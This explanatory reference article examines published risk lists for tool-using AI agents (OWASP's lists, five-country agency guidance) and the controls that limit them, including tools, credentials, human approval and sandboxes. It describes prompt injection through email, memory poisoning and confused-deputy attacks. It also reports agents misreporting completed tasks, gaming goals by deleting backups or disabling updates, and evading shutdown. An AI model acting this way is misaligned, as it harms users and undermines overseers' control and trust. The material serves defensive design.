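# Risk lists for AI agents that use tools, and human approval as a safeguard

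## How a tool-using AI system acts, and where a person can stop it

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, in several steps, toward a goal. A tool is software that the model can call on, such as a web search, a calendar or a program that edits files. Tools let a model that could otherwise only produce text send messages, delete records, spend money and run code, so its mistakes take effect outside the conversation. Security bodies such as the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, have responded with short lists of the main risks, and the cyber security agencies of five countries have issued joint guidance. Most of these documents recommend that a person approve high-impact actions before they happen and that actions a task does not need stay switched off. A high-impact action is costly, is hard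 to undo or affects something outside the user's own workspace.

Both safeguards assume that someone can step in after the model produces an output and before that output takes effect. An email assistant shows fairly clearly where this can happen. Suppose it can read, draft, send and delete messages in one person's mailbox, and the user types "Tell Maria that Thursday suits me."

### The loop

Each time the model runs, it processes a text called the context. The application, which is the ordinary software a developer has written around the model, fills the context with the user's request, any earlier conversation and a description of each tool. The description gives the tool's name, its purpose and the inputs it accepts. The context does not include the tool's code.

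If the task requires Maria's last message, the model then outputs a tool call, which is one request by the agent for a piece of software to do something. Here, the request is to search the mailbox for mail from Maria. It is a short structured text with the name of a tool and its inputs, and nothing has happened to the mailbox yet. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's documentation for developers using its Claude models, states, "The model never runs anything on its own."

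The application then contacts the mail provider and presents a credential, a digital token showing that it may act for this user. The provider returns Maria's message, the application adds it to the context, and the model runs again on the longer text. This time the output may be a call to the sending tool, with Maria's address and a two-line reply. The application sends the reply, adds the confirmation to the context and runs the model once more. If the model now produces a sentence for the user and no further tool call, the loop ends. It can also end for other reasons, such as a limit on output length.

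The application and the mail provider's servers stand between the model's request and Maria's inbox, and either can block the request. *Tool Calling (Function Calling)*, Nette's manual for web developers, describes the model as "the one asking, not the one commanding." But sometimes the company that supplies the model also runs the tool. Anthropic executes calls to web search and a few other tools on its own servers, sometimes several in a row, and the developer's application usually receives the requests together with their results. An approval step in the developer's code would come too late for those calls.

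The model can also decline a request. But its refusals come from the same process as its tool calls, and anything in the context can influence them, including mail the assistant has just read. Prompt injection, which exploits this, is text placed in an agent's input, often in a web page or email, that makes the agent follow someone else's instructions. A stranger might send our user an email that tells the assistant to forward confidential mail. The application fetched that email as material to read, but once it is in the context, it is just more text beside the user's request. The five countries' agencies also use an agent that monitors email as their example in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*.

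### Tools, credentials, approval and undoing

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* describes a very similar case. Excessive agency is OWASP's term for giving a system more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs. In the example, a developer builds an assistant that only has to summarise incoming mail, but picks a mail plug-in that can also send messages. A malicious email then leads the assistant to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. OWASP offers three remedies, to use singly or together: a plug-in that can only read mail, a credential that permits only reading, and a requirement that the user press "send" on every message. These control which tools exist, which credentials the tools carry and whether a call waits for approval. One can add a fourth point of control, which is whether anybody can undo the action afterwards. None of the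 four depends on whether the bad request came from an attacker, an ambiguous instruction or the model's own error.

The list of tools limits what the system can do. If the developer leaves out the tool for sending email, the application has no code to carry out a request to send, whatever led to the request. Developers can divide functions finely. Anthropic's *Gmail*, the list for Claude's own mail connection, has separate entries for searching threads, reading a message, creating a draft, replying, forwarding and sending a new message. Google's *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* advises developers of Android apps to withhold the ability to send email from any model that does not need it. Leaving out a tool works only if the remaining tools are narrow. A tool that runs any command on the computer may restore the functions the developer left out, so OWASP recommends avoiding such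 open-ended tools where possible.

A tool may also be off by default, so the agent cannot use it until someone enables it. For example, according to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, an owner of a Team or Enterprise account has to enable Claude's mail connection before any member can link a mailbox to it. Members can then switch off individual tools, so someone who wants only summaries and drafts can disable sending.

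Credentials limit the assistant from the other end, at the mail provider. Least privilege is the security principle that a program gets only the access its task requires, and for an assistant that summarises mail this means a credential that permits reading and nothing else. The provider then rejects a request to send even if the application passes it on, as Nylas, a company that sells email software to developers, explains in its documentation. This is an important difference from an instruction to the model, since the provider's servers do not consult the model at all. Google offers developers a range of permissions for Gmail, of which these bear on the example:

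| Gmail permission | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Metadata | Seeing labels and headers, but not the body of a message |
| Read-only | Reading messages and settings |
| Send | Sending mail on the user's behalf |
| Compose | Managing drafts and sending mail |
| Modify | Reading, composing and sending, but not permanent deletion that bypasses the trash |
| Full access | Reading, composing, sending and permanently deleting all mail |

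No permission on Google's list covers drafting alone, because the one that lets an application manage drafts also lets it send email. A developer who wants an assistant that drafts but never sends can't enforce that limit through the credential, and must either leave out the sending tool or require the user's approval for every call to it.

Least privilege also applies to whose mail the credential can open. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies cite an email assistant with write access to any inbox as an example of overly broad permissions. Our assistant serves one user, but if it connects through an administrator's account that can open every mailbox in the company, one bad request can reach all of them.

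A sandbox also restricts access. It is an enclosed environment in which software limits the files, programs and network addresses that a running action can reach. Suppose the assistant has to run a small program to open an attachment from Maria. In a sandbox without a network connection, that program could process the attachment but could not send its contents to an outside server. The sandbox would not restrict a reply that the assistant sends through its ordinary mail tool. Anthropic's manual for Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software, distinguishes permission settings, which determine whether the agent asks before an action, from the sandbox, which determines what the action can reach once it runs.

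Approval applies when the agent has both the tool for an action and a credential that permits it. An approval prompt stops the agent until a person allows or refuses the pending action. For example, after the model produces the call to send the reply to Maria, the application holds it back, shows the user the address and the text, and waits. The Model Context Protocol, a shared specification for connecting models to tools, recommends that a human should always be able to deny a tool call and that applications should present such prompts. It doesn't prescribe a particular form of interaction, so a lot depends on each developer.

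An approval default makes actions of a given kind wait for a person's approval unless someone changes the setting. When Anthropic gave Claude the ability to send Gmail messages in August 2026, it made approval the default. Users could change this, and 9to5Google remarked that a request for a reply could then send the response "sight-unseen". According to Engadget's *How to let Claude send emails for you* (2026), tools that only read start on "Always allow" and tools that write or delete start on "Needs approval"; the third option is "Block". If a sending tool is off by default, someone has to change a setting before the assistant can send anything, whereas under an approval default the assistant can propose a message at any moment and the user can send it with one click.

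A user who tires of approval prompts can create an allow rule, a stored permission that lets a class of actions run without them. For example, setting the reply tool to "Always allow" covers the answer to Maria and every later reply, whatever the recipient or text, so the user has in effect approved messages before they are written. On Team and Enterprise plans, Anthropic lets the account's owners decide whether members may waive the prompt.

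An automated reviewer, which is a model or classifier, can also allow or block each pending action in place of the user. In Anthropic's Auto mode, Claude can send mail without asking unless an automated check flags the action as risky or the organisation requires approval. Anthropic warns that the check can miss risky actions. When an assistant sorts mail overnight, nobody is there to answer a prompt, so something has to take the user's place. In unattended runs of Claude Code, a call that needs approval fails unless the developer has arranged approval beforehand, for instance with an allow rule.

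Controls that apply a fixed rule differ in an important way from controls that rely on a model's judgement. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) contrasts a rule that permits reading within one folder with the question of whether an action serves the user's task. Software can check the folder rule with the same result every time, but answering the question requires inference about things the user may never have stated. In the mailbox example, "reply only to addresses at our company" is a fixed rule if the application enforces it in code, while "send only what I would have wanted to send" requires judgement.

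A user can type an instruction such as "don't send anything until I have read it" into the conversation, but this is not a reliable control. According to Anthropic, the automated reviewer in Claude Code treats such instructions as grounds for blocking an action. However, the reviewer works from the transcript, and the instruction may be lost when the software condenses a long conversation. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, a stored prohibition that the software applies in every mode.

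The assistant's four abilities differ in how far their effects can be undone. Reading doesn't change the mailbox, but nobody can take back what the assistant has learned and passed on. A draft is harmless until someone sends it, and Nylas points out that the user can delete one produced by a prompt injection with a single click. Once the assistant sends a message to Maria, neither the user nor the assistant can recall it. A deleted message can be restored from the trash, but Google warns in its *Method* entry for permanent deletion that the operation "cannot be undone" and advises using the trash instead. Permanent deletion also requires the full-access permission, so a developer whose assistant only moves messages to the trash can request a narrower credential.

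People can undo an action only if they notice it. OWASP therefore recommends logging what the assistant does and capping how many messages it can send in a given time, though it concedes that these measures limit the damage rather than prevent it. With a cap of ten messages an hour, the first ten recipients would still get messages, but the user would have time to find out before the assistant had written to everyone in the address book.

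### What an awareness list is for

An awareness list is a short published list of a technology's main risks, meant to inform the people who build or buy it, not to certify compliance. OWASP's current list for language-model applications (OWASP, 2026) is written for developers, system architects, security teams and security executives. It gives an explanation, attack scenarios and countermeasures for each risk. A developer could learn from it, for example, that an incoming email can steer an assistant.

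Companies have used OWASP's older risk list, the Top 10 for web applications, as a standard since it first appeared in 2003, but OWASP calls it "primarily an awareness document" and the bare minimum for coding or testing. OWASP's reason is that the entries describe risks, many of which have no simple test. Insecure design, an entry in the 2021 edition, is beyond most forms of testing, and checking whether a company's logging works in practice requires interviewing people and looking at how they handled real incidents. For requirements that a tester can verify, OWASP refers readers to a separate document, the Application Security Verification Standard. According to *OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026), by the security firm NVISO, OWASP first meant the list as a set of vulnerabilities to fix immediately, but the categories have become so broad that half of them each cover more than 30 catalogued types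 of weakness.

Awareness lists contain advice such as "Have a person approve high-impact actions." A standard for the email assistant would have to state this advice as requirements that someone could test. For example, it could require that a request to send fail when the credential permits only reading, or that no message be sent before the user has seen the recipient and the text.

An entry's rank also doesn't measure how likely the harm is or how severe it would be. Practitioners placed prompt injection first in OWASP's August 2026 list, even though Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reported that the number of recorded incidents was relatively low. Their ranking is a judgement about what deserves attention, so a reader can't use it to work out the chance that a particular assistant will forward the wrong email.

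## How the published risk lists were compiled

Until August 2026, OWASP ranked the risks in its Top 10 for LLM (large language model) Applications by practitioners' votes alone. For the current edition, it also counted recorded incidents. Two other documents deal specifically with agents. OWASP published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025, and six government agencies published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* in May 2026. OWASP's announcement of the agentic list describes no vote or weighting, and the agencies' guidance has no section on method, so readers can examine the evidence for the LLM list more closely than the evidence for the other two.

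### Authors, readers and choice of entries

The first edition of the LLM list appeared in 2023. Steve Wilson, who founded the project, told the software security company ReversingLabs that the risks were purely theoretical at that point. The second edition has 2025 in its title, but its cover is dated 18 November 2024. The third came out in the first days of August 2026. A week later, OWASP's landing page still presented the 2025 list as the latest, according to Eric (2026) in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, published on the Taiwanese technology site iThome.

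For each edition, hundreds of practitioners voted on which risks matter most, according to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026). Strategize Your Career's *AI Security*, a newsletter article, reports more than 600 contributors in over 18 countries. Wilson led the 2026 edition with Rock Lambros. The entries have changed along with the ranks. The 2023 list included insecure plug-ins, model theft and overreliance, while the 2025 list added entries for misinformation, the leaking of system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to the model) and weaknesses in the databases from which a model retrieves text.

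OWASP wrote its agentic list, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, because it found that one entry on excessive agency no longer covered the subject. The list is meant for the people who build and defend agents and the organisations that adopt them. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, who led the work, report hundreds of contributors and thousands of comments. A review board included people from the US standards institute NIST, the Alan Turing Institute, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, Oracle, Cisco and the agent security company Zenity.

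The three leaders say they designed the entries in response to real incidents, and their announcement names a case for six of the ten. The four without one are identity and privilege abuse, insecure messages between agents, cascading failures, and what OWASP calls human-agent trust exploitation, in which a polished explanation persuades a person to approve a harmful action. The last of these is directly relevant to approval as a safeguard, and in the announcement it is based on the contributors' judgement. The announcement also gives no reasons for the order of the entries.

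The Australian Signals Directorate wrote the agencies' guidance with the cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom and two US bodies, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency. They wrote it for government, critical infrastructure and industry, specifically organisations that design, develop, deploy or operate agents. The guidance sorts the risks into five groups without ranking them: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability.

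The agencies' guidance illustrates the risks with hypothetical scenarios. In one, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and an attacker who compromises a minor tool can alter contracts and approve payments. The agencies may well know of incidents that never became public, but readers can't check the scenarios against real cases. The agencies still advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

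The three documents overlap a good deal, but they are not independent of one another. National cyber security agencies reviewed the agentic list before publication, and Sotiropoulos and his co-leads quote praise for it from one unnamed agency. Agreement between OWASP and the agencies is therefore somewhat weaker evidence than it would be if the two groups had worked separately.

### How OWASP combined votes and incidents in 2026

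For the 2026 edition, the project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. It then built classifiers, programs that assign each record to a category. According to Wilson, 6,639 records had enough detail to sort, which leaves 1,075, or about 14%, outside the count.

OWASP gave the vote about three quarters of the weight and the incident record one quarter. The project leads justified the split by saying that the list was a consensus product that "one noisy year of data" should not overturn. They said a quarter was enough to move an entry by a tier where the vote and the incident record differed widely.

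Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a close reading by a security vendor, compares the two sources for several entries. Together with the accounts in Help Net Security and Infosecurity Magazine, it gives the following picture:

| Entry | Rank in 2025 | Rank in 2026 | Vote and incident record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | First in the vote; outside the ten by incidents alone |
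| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | Close agreement |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 | Agreement that agents are where damage occurs |
| Unbounded consumption (runaway use of computing resources) | 10 | 6 | Practitioners' votes drove the rise |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | Near the bottom of the vote; near the top by incidents |

These accounts give the weights but not the formula, which can change the order of the list. Prompt injection came first in the vote and would have been eleventh at best by incidents. If OWASP had taken a weighted average of the ranks, prompt injection would have averaged at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Sensitive information disclosure would have ranked first, with an average of 2, if it had come second on both counts.

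So OWASP presumably used another method, and may have combined scores instead of ranks. A big enough lead in the vote can then outweigh a near absence of incidents. In an invented example on a hundred-point scale, prompt injection scores 100 with the voters and 5 on incidents, while disclosure scores 75 on both. The weighted totals are 76.25 and 75, so prompt injection narrowly stays first.

The project leads may have settled the order by argument. Invicti says prompt injection kept first place mainly because of OWASP's explanation for the low count, but ReversingLabs reports that the 75/25 balance determined every final rank. These accounts are hard to reconcile unless prompt injection had a very large lead among voters.

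### The dispute over prompt injection

OWASP says the low count understates the risk because of a "defense effect". Security teams work hard to block prompt injection, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. Advait Patel, a security engineer who leads another OWASP project, gave ReversingLabs the same explanation and took the low count as a sign that the defences work.

Defences may plausibly explain why few prompt injection attacks are recorded, but the count alone can't establish this. The count would also be low if attackers rarely tried or rarely gained anything. OWASP also treated the two large disagreements between the vote and the incident record differently. For misinformation it accepted the record as a correction to the vote, but for prompt injection it kept the voters' view and attributed the low count to defences. Both decisions could be right, since defences can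 lower an incident count but can't raise it. However, the incident data did not really test prompt injection's first place, because OWASP had an explanation for a low count and would have taken a high one as confirming the vote.

But Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them, and that practitioners now regard prompt injection as unavoidable. If so, many injections should be succeeding. The number of reports could still be low, because limits on an agent's tools and credentials may prevent a successful injection from doing harm, and people don't report harmless injections. The protection would then come mostly from the software around the model.

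Prompt injection may also have a low count because the classifiers put those cases in other categories. When an email assistant forwards confidential mail after reading a stranger's message, a classifier could label the incident prompt injection for its cause, sensitive information disclosure for its result, or excessive agency for the permission that made it possible. If each record got one label and the classifiers favoured results, very few incidents would be counted as prompt injection even if it caused many of them.

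Several kinds of evidence could separate these explanations:

- **Records of attempts.** Companies that monitor their agents could publish how many injections they detect and how many succeed. OWASP's reply predicts many attempts and few successes. If attempts are also rare, defence is not the main reason for the low count.
- **Comparisons between systems.** Weakly defended agents should suffer more successful injections than well-defended agents that do similar work. Investigators would have to look for the cases themselves, since a company with weak defences may also be bad at noticing and reporting them.
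- **Channels with little defence.** Invicti describes instructions hidden in images, audio and video as a mostly undefended route. Heavy defence can't explain a shortage of incidents there, although attackers may simply not have turned to it yet.
- **Relabelled incidents.** People could read a sample of the 6,639 records and note every contributing cause. If prompt injection turned up often as a second or third cause, the method of sorting would account for much of the gap.

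Whether prompt injection belongs in first place matters less for system design than it might seem. The project leads advise developers to assume that the model will be fooled and to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when it is. This approach also limits the damage from ordinary errors, so a developer has reason to follow the advice even if prompt injection belongs in sixth place.

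### Excessive agency, from eighth to third

Excessive agency ranked eighth in the 2023 edition, sixth in 2025 and third in 2026. Unbounded consumption rose four places in 2026, so Invicti is wrong to call excessive agency's three-place climb the biggest on the list. But excessive agency's rise has better support than most, because the practitioners' vote and the incident record both pointed to agents. Jeremy London of Keeper Security, which sells password and access management, told ReversingLabs that the rise came from a change in what people build. He said most early applications were chat interfaces or tools that performed a single step, but by 2026 systems with memory, file access and several steps of independent action had become normal.

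The three ranks are not directly comparable, though. OWASP renamed, merged and replaced entries between editions, so the ranks of eighth in 2023 and sixth in 2025 come from different sets of risks. The 2026 rank also comes from a different method. An entry's rank can even change just because other entries move. Improper output handling, the risk that software acts on a model's output without checking it, fell from fifth to tenth even though OWASP widened the entry. Patel attributes the fall to the greater urgency of other risks on the list.

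London's explanation also raises the question of whether agents have become more dangerous or only more common. If companies run ten times as many agents, each as likely to do damage as before, recorded incidents will rise about tenfold. That would be a good reason to give excessive agency more attention, but it would not show that a given agent had become more dangerous. To tell the difference, OWASP would need to know how many agents are in use or, better, how many actions they take.

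Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, disputes the high rank for another reason. He argues that a system can repair its own security flaws only if it has enough freedom to act, so cutting back its agency makes it both less capable and less secure. Neither the vote nor the incident count measures this benefit. An incident database, for example, doesn't include flaws that an agent fixed because it had the access to do so. Still, his argument supports broad access only for agents that repair flaws, not for those with other jobs, such as summarising mail.

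Excessive agency also fits awkwardly in the LLM list. The project leads say that this list covers a model as a component of an application, and that once a model has tools, memory between sessions and downstream effects, the risk belongs to the agentic list. Excessive agency is largely about tools and their effects. OWASP handles this with cross-references, and Invicti advises anyone who deploys agents to read both lists. The entry ranks third among the risks of language-model applications in general, many of which have no tools, so its rank may understate its importance for an agent that can send mail or delete files.

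### Voters, sponsors and incident records

The vote still decides most of the ranking, so it matters who votes. The published accounts report hundreds of voters but don't say how OWASP recruited them, how many build agents, or how many work for companies that sell protection against these risks. People who defend systems against attack know attacks well but probably see less of the ordinary errors that reach a customer service desk, which might be why they placed misinformation so low. Earlier editions may also influence later votes. Prompt injection has headed the list every time, and practitioners who have planned their work around the list may be inclined to name it again.

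The project has open commercial ties. A month after the list appeared, OWASP (2026) announced F5, WitnessAI, Evoke Security and Mondoo as new sponsors. All four sell security products, and the same announcement promoted a directory of AI security products. Wilson is an executive at Exabeam, another security company. In the announcement, Michael Bargury of Zenity, who sat on the review board for the agentic list, welcomed excessive agency's third-place ranking and said that it "tells enterprises where to start". SC Media produced its summary of the list in partnership with OWASP.

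Many of the people who shape and publicise the list gain when buyers worry about agents, though none of this shows that a sponsor changed a rank. OWASP has faced a complaint about vendor influence before, over an entry called A7 on its web list. Waratek, itself a security vendor, objected that lacking a particular product is not a vulnerability, and argued that vendors should supply data but not lead where they appear to benefit. The excessive agency entry is fairly safe from such objections because its main remedies are to remove tools and narrow permissions, and a developer can often do both without buying anything.

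The incident data could in principle correct for the voters' interests and habits, but public databases have their own biases. A vulnerability database records flaws that someone found and reported, whether or not anyone exploited them, while a database of harms records damage, often from press reports. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a separate public index with more than 7,000 entries, combines both kinds of source. According to the project page *genai incidents*, its scripts take AI-related entries from several vulnerability databases, add records from an OECD incident monitor and merge the duplicates. In such an index, a flaw that a researcher found in an unused program and a company's loss of customer data can each count as one record.

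An article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, argues against measuring security by the number of vulnerabilities a project has fixed. That number rises when volunteers look harder or search tools improve, and falls when engineers are afraid to be candid about mistakes. Counts of agent incidents have the same problem, because a company has to notice that something went wrong, recognise its agent as the cause and decide to tell someone. A deleted production database is hard to overlook, but a slightly wrong email to a client may never be recorded.

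OWASP had more useful data for its 2017 web list. According to its *Top 10 2017 Methodology and Data*, it used submissions from 23 contributors covering about 114,000 applications, counted the applications in which each vulnerability appeared at least once, and published the raw data. Anyone could therefore calculate the share of tested applications that had a given vulnerability. The 2026 corpus was compiled from incidents and has no matching count of systems that ran without one.

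The classifiers are another source of error, and reports on the 2026 method give no error rate for them. If they misclassified one record in twenty, about 330 of the 6,639 would be in the wrong category. That would hardly affect a category with thousands of records, but it could move a small one, such as prompt injection, several places in the ranking.

The security writer Daniel Miessler made a broader criticism of OWASP's lists before this edition. In his view, a few experts do their best with limited data and a spreadsheet, and the formulas are "jazz hands" that hide this. He thinks the results are usually very good, and mainly wants OWASP to be frank about the process. The leads of the 2026 edition go some way towards this by stating the weights, admitting that the data are noisy and reporting where the two sources disagree.

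The ranking is good evidence that experienced people regard excessive agency as a serious problem, and modest evidence that it has caused a considerable share of recorded incidents. It does not include probabilities or measure the gaps between places, so the third and fourth risks could be nearly level or far apart.

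## The risks a list for tool-using systems should cover

A developer can't read probabilities off a risk list but can still use it as a checklist, and then it matters most whether anything is missing. OWASP numbers its ten agentic entries ASI01 to ASI10 and mostly names them after a technique or a part of the system, while the agencies' five categories follow kinds of weakness. The two are easier to compare if one sorts the risks by how harm arises. The following six groups are this reference's own synthesis, and neither OWASP nor the agencies use them:

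- Outsiders steer the agent.
- The agent can reach too much.
- The agent does harm with no attacker involved.
- Errors spread or use up resources.
- People trust the agent's output too readily.
- Nobody can reconstruct who or what caused an action.

An incident often involves risks from several groups. For example, a stranger's email may steer an assistant, but the damage depends on what the assistant can access. The grouping is still useful because a control that works well against one group of risks may do nothing against another.

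### Outsiders steer the agent

Prompt injection works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares it with SQL injection, an older weakness of websites in which text a visitor typed into a form could run as a database command. Developers can fix that weakness by passing the visitor's text to the database so that it is never treated as a command. No equivalent fix exists for a language model, because it only predicts the next piece of text from everything before it. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection.

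OWASP calls the outcome agent goal hijack (ASI01), because the attacker's goal replaces the user's. In an example from *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), much like the malicious emails described earlier, a message in a thread turns a request for a summary into an instruction to send earlier messages and their attachments to an outsider.

The most direct control is to limit what the agent can do once it has read an outsider's text. David C recommends a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model should have only a party's privileges while it processes that party's text. A stranger has no right to send mail from the user's account, so an assistant reading the stranger's message shouldn't have that right either. But if applied strictly, this rule would stop our assistant from reading Maria's message and answering it in the same run, and the user would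 have to send the reply.

An attacker can also work through the agent's memory (ASI06). Many agents save notes and summaries, retrieve them in later sessions, and treat any false statement stored there as fact. Berenstein (2025), in *OWASP top 10 for agentic applications 2026*, gives the example of a booking agent that approves bookings at inflated rates because it has stored fake flight prices. Deleting the attacker's original message doesn't remove the stored note, so the effect can last for weeks. Sotiropoulos adds that developers increasingly adapt agents through memory instead of retraining the model, which moves a risk from the controlled setting of training into daily operation. Controls should apply when the agent writes to memory. Chris Hughes (2025), who sat on the agentic list's review board, writes in his newsletter *Resilient Cyber* that OWASP advises checking each entry before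 the software stores it, separating users' sessions and accepting only authenticated sources.

Compromised components (ASI04) can cause harm even if the model does everything right. Agents often load tools and stored instructions from third parties while they run. In another of Berenstein's examples, an agent connects to a server that poses as a legitimate mail service and secretly copies every message to an attacker. The agent sends the email the user asked for, and no instruction to the model would help. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend restricting agents to a regularly checked list of approved tools and versions. They also recommend writing tool descriptions in a standard format without persuasive language, because models choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often.

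Where several agents work together, an outsider can forge or alter the messages between them (ASI07). An attacker might, for instance, register a fake agent that the others accept as legitimate. The usual control is authentication, in which each agent has its own cryptographic identity and signs its messages. However, a signature proves only which agent sent a message. If an attacker has hijacked that agent's goal, its harmful instructions will still carry a valid signature, so the system also needs limits on what the receiving agent may do.

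### The agent can reach too much

An agent can do a lot of damage without exceeding its permissions. OWASP calls this tool misuse (ASI02) and defines it, in a passage that Hughes quotes, as unsafe or unintended use of a legitimate tool within the agent's authorised privileges. Sotiropoulos describes a tool that accepts loosely worded requests, such as one to clean out old items. An attacker's text leads the agent to treat valid records as old and delete them. The permission system does not block the deletion because the agent is allowed to delete records.

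Developers also have to examine what the tools can do together, because checking each one separately may miss harmful combinations. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a longer catalogue of threats, points out that an agent can fetch sensitive data with one permitted tool and then include it in a reply that the wrong person sees. OWASP's general remedy is "least agency", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* (2025) explains as granting only the minimum autonomy that safe, bounded tasks require. Least agency extends least privilege from what an agent may access to how much it may do unasked.

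Borrowed identity (ASI03) is a risk because developers often let an agent use a person's login or a shared service account instead of its own account, and the agent may then pass the credential on. In Sotiropoulos's example, a programming assistant holds a powerful token for managing a company's code. During a handoff, the token reaches a second agent that was supposed to have few privileges, so anyone who can instruct that agent can publish or delete private code. OWASP warns that machine accounts may lack the oversight that comes with a person's login session. The most direct control is a credential that covers one task and then expires, so a leaked copy soon becomes useless.

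Unexpected code execution (ASI05) can bypass the limits of a short tool list, because an agent that runs its own programs can do whatever its computer account permits. Berenstein describes a coding agent that tries to repair a failed build and runs commands that delete a company's live data. The most direct safeguard is a sandbox that cannot reach the live systems. According to Hughes, OWASP also recommends that a person approve code before it runs with elevated privileges.

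### The procurement agent and the confused deputy

The agencies' procurement scenario shows how excessive access builds up. An organisation sets up an agent to approve purchases and correspond with suppliers on its own. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to the finance systems, email and the store of contracts, and it reviews these permissions only at the start. Other agents gradually come to rely on the procurement agent's output without checking it. This all happens before an attacker appears, and each decision probably looked reasonable to the people who made it.

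An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow that nobody considered dangerous because it did little by itself. Through this tool, the attacker can use the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. The finance system records each payment as an action by the trusted procurement agent, so the logs look normal and the organisation takes longer to notice the attack.

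The agencies call this a confused deputy, meaning that an attacker uses a trusted agent to do what the attacker could not do directly. The deputy is a program that acts for others with its own authority, and the confusion is over whose authority lies behind a request. Suppose a clerk is allowed to request purchases but not to approve payments. The finance system refuses a payment request from the clerk, but if the clerk gets the procurement agent to submit the request, the system checks the agent's credential, which permits payments, and pays. The check works as designed, but it examines the agent's permission when it should examine the clerk's.

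A confused deputy problem differs from credential theft. An attacker who steals the procurement agent's credential can contact the finance system without the agent, and the organisation can stop this by cancelling the credential and issuing a new one. In the clerk's case, the credential never leaves the agent, so issuing a new one would not prevent the misuse.

OWASP's remedy is to give the agent only the permissions it needs to act for each user and to check whether the person behind a request is allowed to perform the action. In a chain of agents, each agent has to pass on the requester's identity with the request. Berenstein describes a low-privilege agent that relays an instruction to a finance agent, which transfers the money because the request came from inside the company. The finance agent could refuse if it also received the original requester's name.

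This remedy doesn't fully protect our email assistant, though. The user is entitled to send mail from her own account, so the action passes a check on her authority even when a stranger's message prompted it. The stranger has no session of his own for the software to check. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable". He says developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but with a model they can only reduce the likelihood and impact of confusion. He advises them to work out the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools, and to avoid using a model if the system can't tolerate the remaining risk.

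In the procurement case, several controls could have interrupted the attack without anyone having to recognise it while it was happening. A narrower credential would have kept the contracts out of reach. The system could also have checked permissions for each request instead of relying on a single review at the start. If payments above some amount had needed a person's approval, the attacker would also have had to get past that person.

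### Harm without an attacker

An agent can misread a request. If the user knows two people called Maria and says "Tell Maria that Thursday suits me", the agent may send the message to the wrong one, even with the right tool and a valid credential. It may also overreach, which means doing more than the user asked, for example by cancelling another Thursday appointment that the user wanted to keep. Restricting access helps only partly, since an email assistant has to send email. A more direct control is to show the user the exact recipient and action beforehand, at least when the result is hard to undo.

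Agents can also find shortcuts that satisfy a goal as stated but defeat its purpose, which researchers call specification gaming. In the agencies' example, an agent whose goal is to keep a system running as much as possible disables security updates because they require restarts. In a similar example from Berenstein, an agent that has to reduce storage costs deletes the company's backups.

Adding the missing condition to the goal covers only the shortcuts that someone has thought of. The agencies recommend both explicit prohibitions and hard constraints that the agent cannot override. The storage agent needs permission to delete some files to do its job, so its developer has to separate those files from the backups and enforce the boundary in software.

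The list should also cover deceptive behaviour. The agencies say that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid being shut down or constrained, may conceal weaknesses it has found, or may behave differently under evaluation. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks in a live laboratory interacting with agents that had email accounts, persistent memory and command-line access. In several cases, an agent reported that it had completed a task when the state of the system contradicted the report.

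One of these agents had no tool for deleting email. In a conflict over a confidential matter, it disabled its email client entirely, without reliably checking that the sensitive information was gone. The lack of a deletion tool didn't prevent this drastic action, because the agent still had broad command-line access.

Shapira and colleagues encouraged the participants to break the agents and placed no restrictions on the agents' use of tools, so their cases show that such failures are possible but not how often they occur in ordinary use. They also explain that words such as "believed" refer only to observable behaviour. It hardly matters for the choice of control whether a false report came from something like intent or from a plain error, because the remedy in both cases is to compare the report with a record that the agent doesn't produce. If the assistant reports that it has answered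 Maria, the application can check with the mail provider whether the message exists.

### Errors spread and resources run out

In a system of several agents, one agent's output becomes another's input, so a single mistake can spread (ASI08). Sotiropoulos gives the example of a detection agent that mistakes harmless network traffic for an attack. Other agents accept the alert, isolate parts of the network and shut down services, causing an outage. If each agent passes its output to three others, a false alert reaches nine agents at the second handoff, and they may all act before a person has read the first message.

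The most direct controls are checks at each handoff and boundaries that keep a failure within one part of the system. The agencies also suggest redundant agents that validate one another's outputs. This probably helps with random errors, but agents built on the same model may miss the same things, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. A fixed rule doesn't have this problem. For example, the software could refuse to isolate more than one part of a network without a person's approval.

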